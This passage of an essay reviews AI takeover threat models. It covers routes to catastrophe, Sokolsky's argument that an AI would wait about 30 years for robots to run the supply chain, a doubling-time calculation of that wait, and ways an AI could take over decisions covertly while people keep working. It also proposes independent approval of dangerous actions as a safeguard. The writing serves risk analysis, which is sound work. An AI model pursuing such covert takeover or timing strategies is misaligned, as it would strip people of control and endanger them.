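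The third route requires a new physical technology, such as the self-replicating machines in Yudkowsky's story. This is the only route on which slow experiments prevent a fast catastrophe, because the AI has to learn things that nobody knows. They don't prevent a slower one. An AI that spent three years helping companies with their experiments could learn a great deal from work the companies paid for.

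Luuk concludes that governments and companies should worry less about how intelligent an AI is and more about what it can reach. They should require independent approval for dangerous actions, and a physical step where possible. These measures would help on all three routes. Luuk acknowledges a drawback, which is that companies make money by giving agents broad access and lose time with every approval. The ten million people who set up Muse did so because it could act for them.

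### Lasting without people

An AI might not survive a catastrophe that kills or disempowers people, because its computers need electricity and spare parts. If it got rid of everyone who maintained power stations and made chips, it would shut down within months or years, depending on how much it had stockpiled. Sokolsky therefore expects an AI with long-term goals to wait until robots can run the whole supply chain, which he estimates will take 30 years.

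This is a good argument that an AI that plans ahead and wants to survive wouldn't attack suddenly. It doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care what happens to it afterwards, or one that misjudges how much it depends on people. Sokolsky accepts the first exception. An AI could also keep people working while taking over the important decisions. Chip production would continue, and the workers might notice little difference at first.

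The length of the wait depends mainly on how fast robots could build more robots. Suppose that running the economy without people would take a thousand times as many capable robots as exist when the AI starts. That is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The wait is 30 years, as Sokolsky predicts, if the number of robots doubles every three years, and ten years if it doubles every year. Once robots do most of the mining, transport and assembly, the doubling time might fall to a few months, but the early doublings would still depend on human workers and ordinary factories.

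An AI might not have to arrange any of this in secret. Companies already want robots that can do more kinds of work and factories that need fewer people, because both save money. If they succeed, people will have built the industry an AI would need to operate without them, and nobody will be able to tell from the construction what the AI intends.
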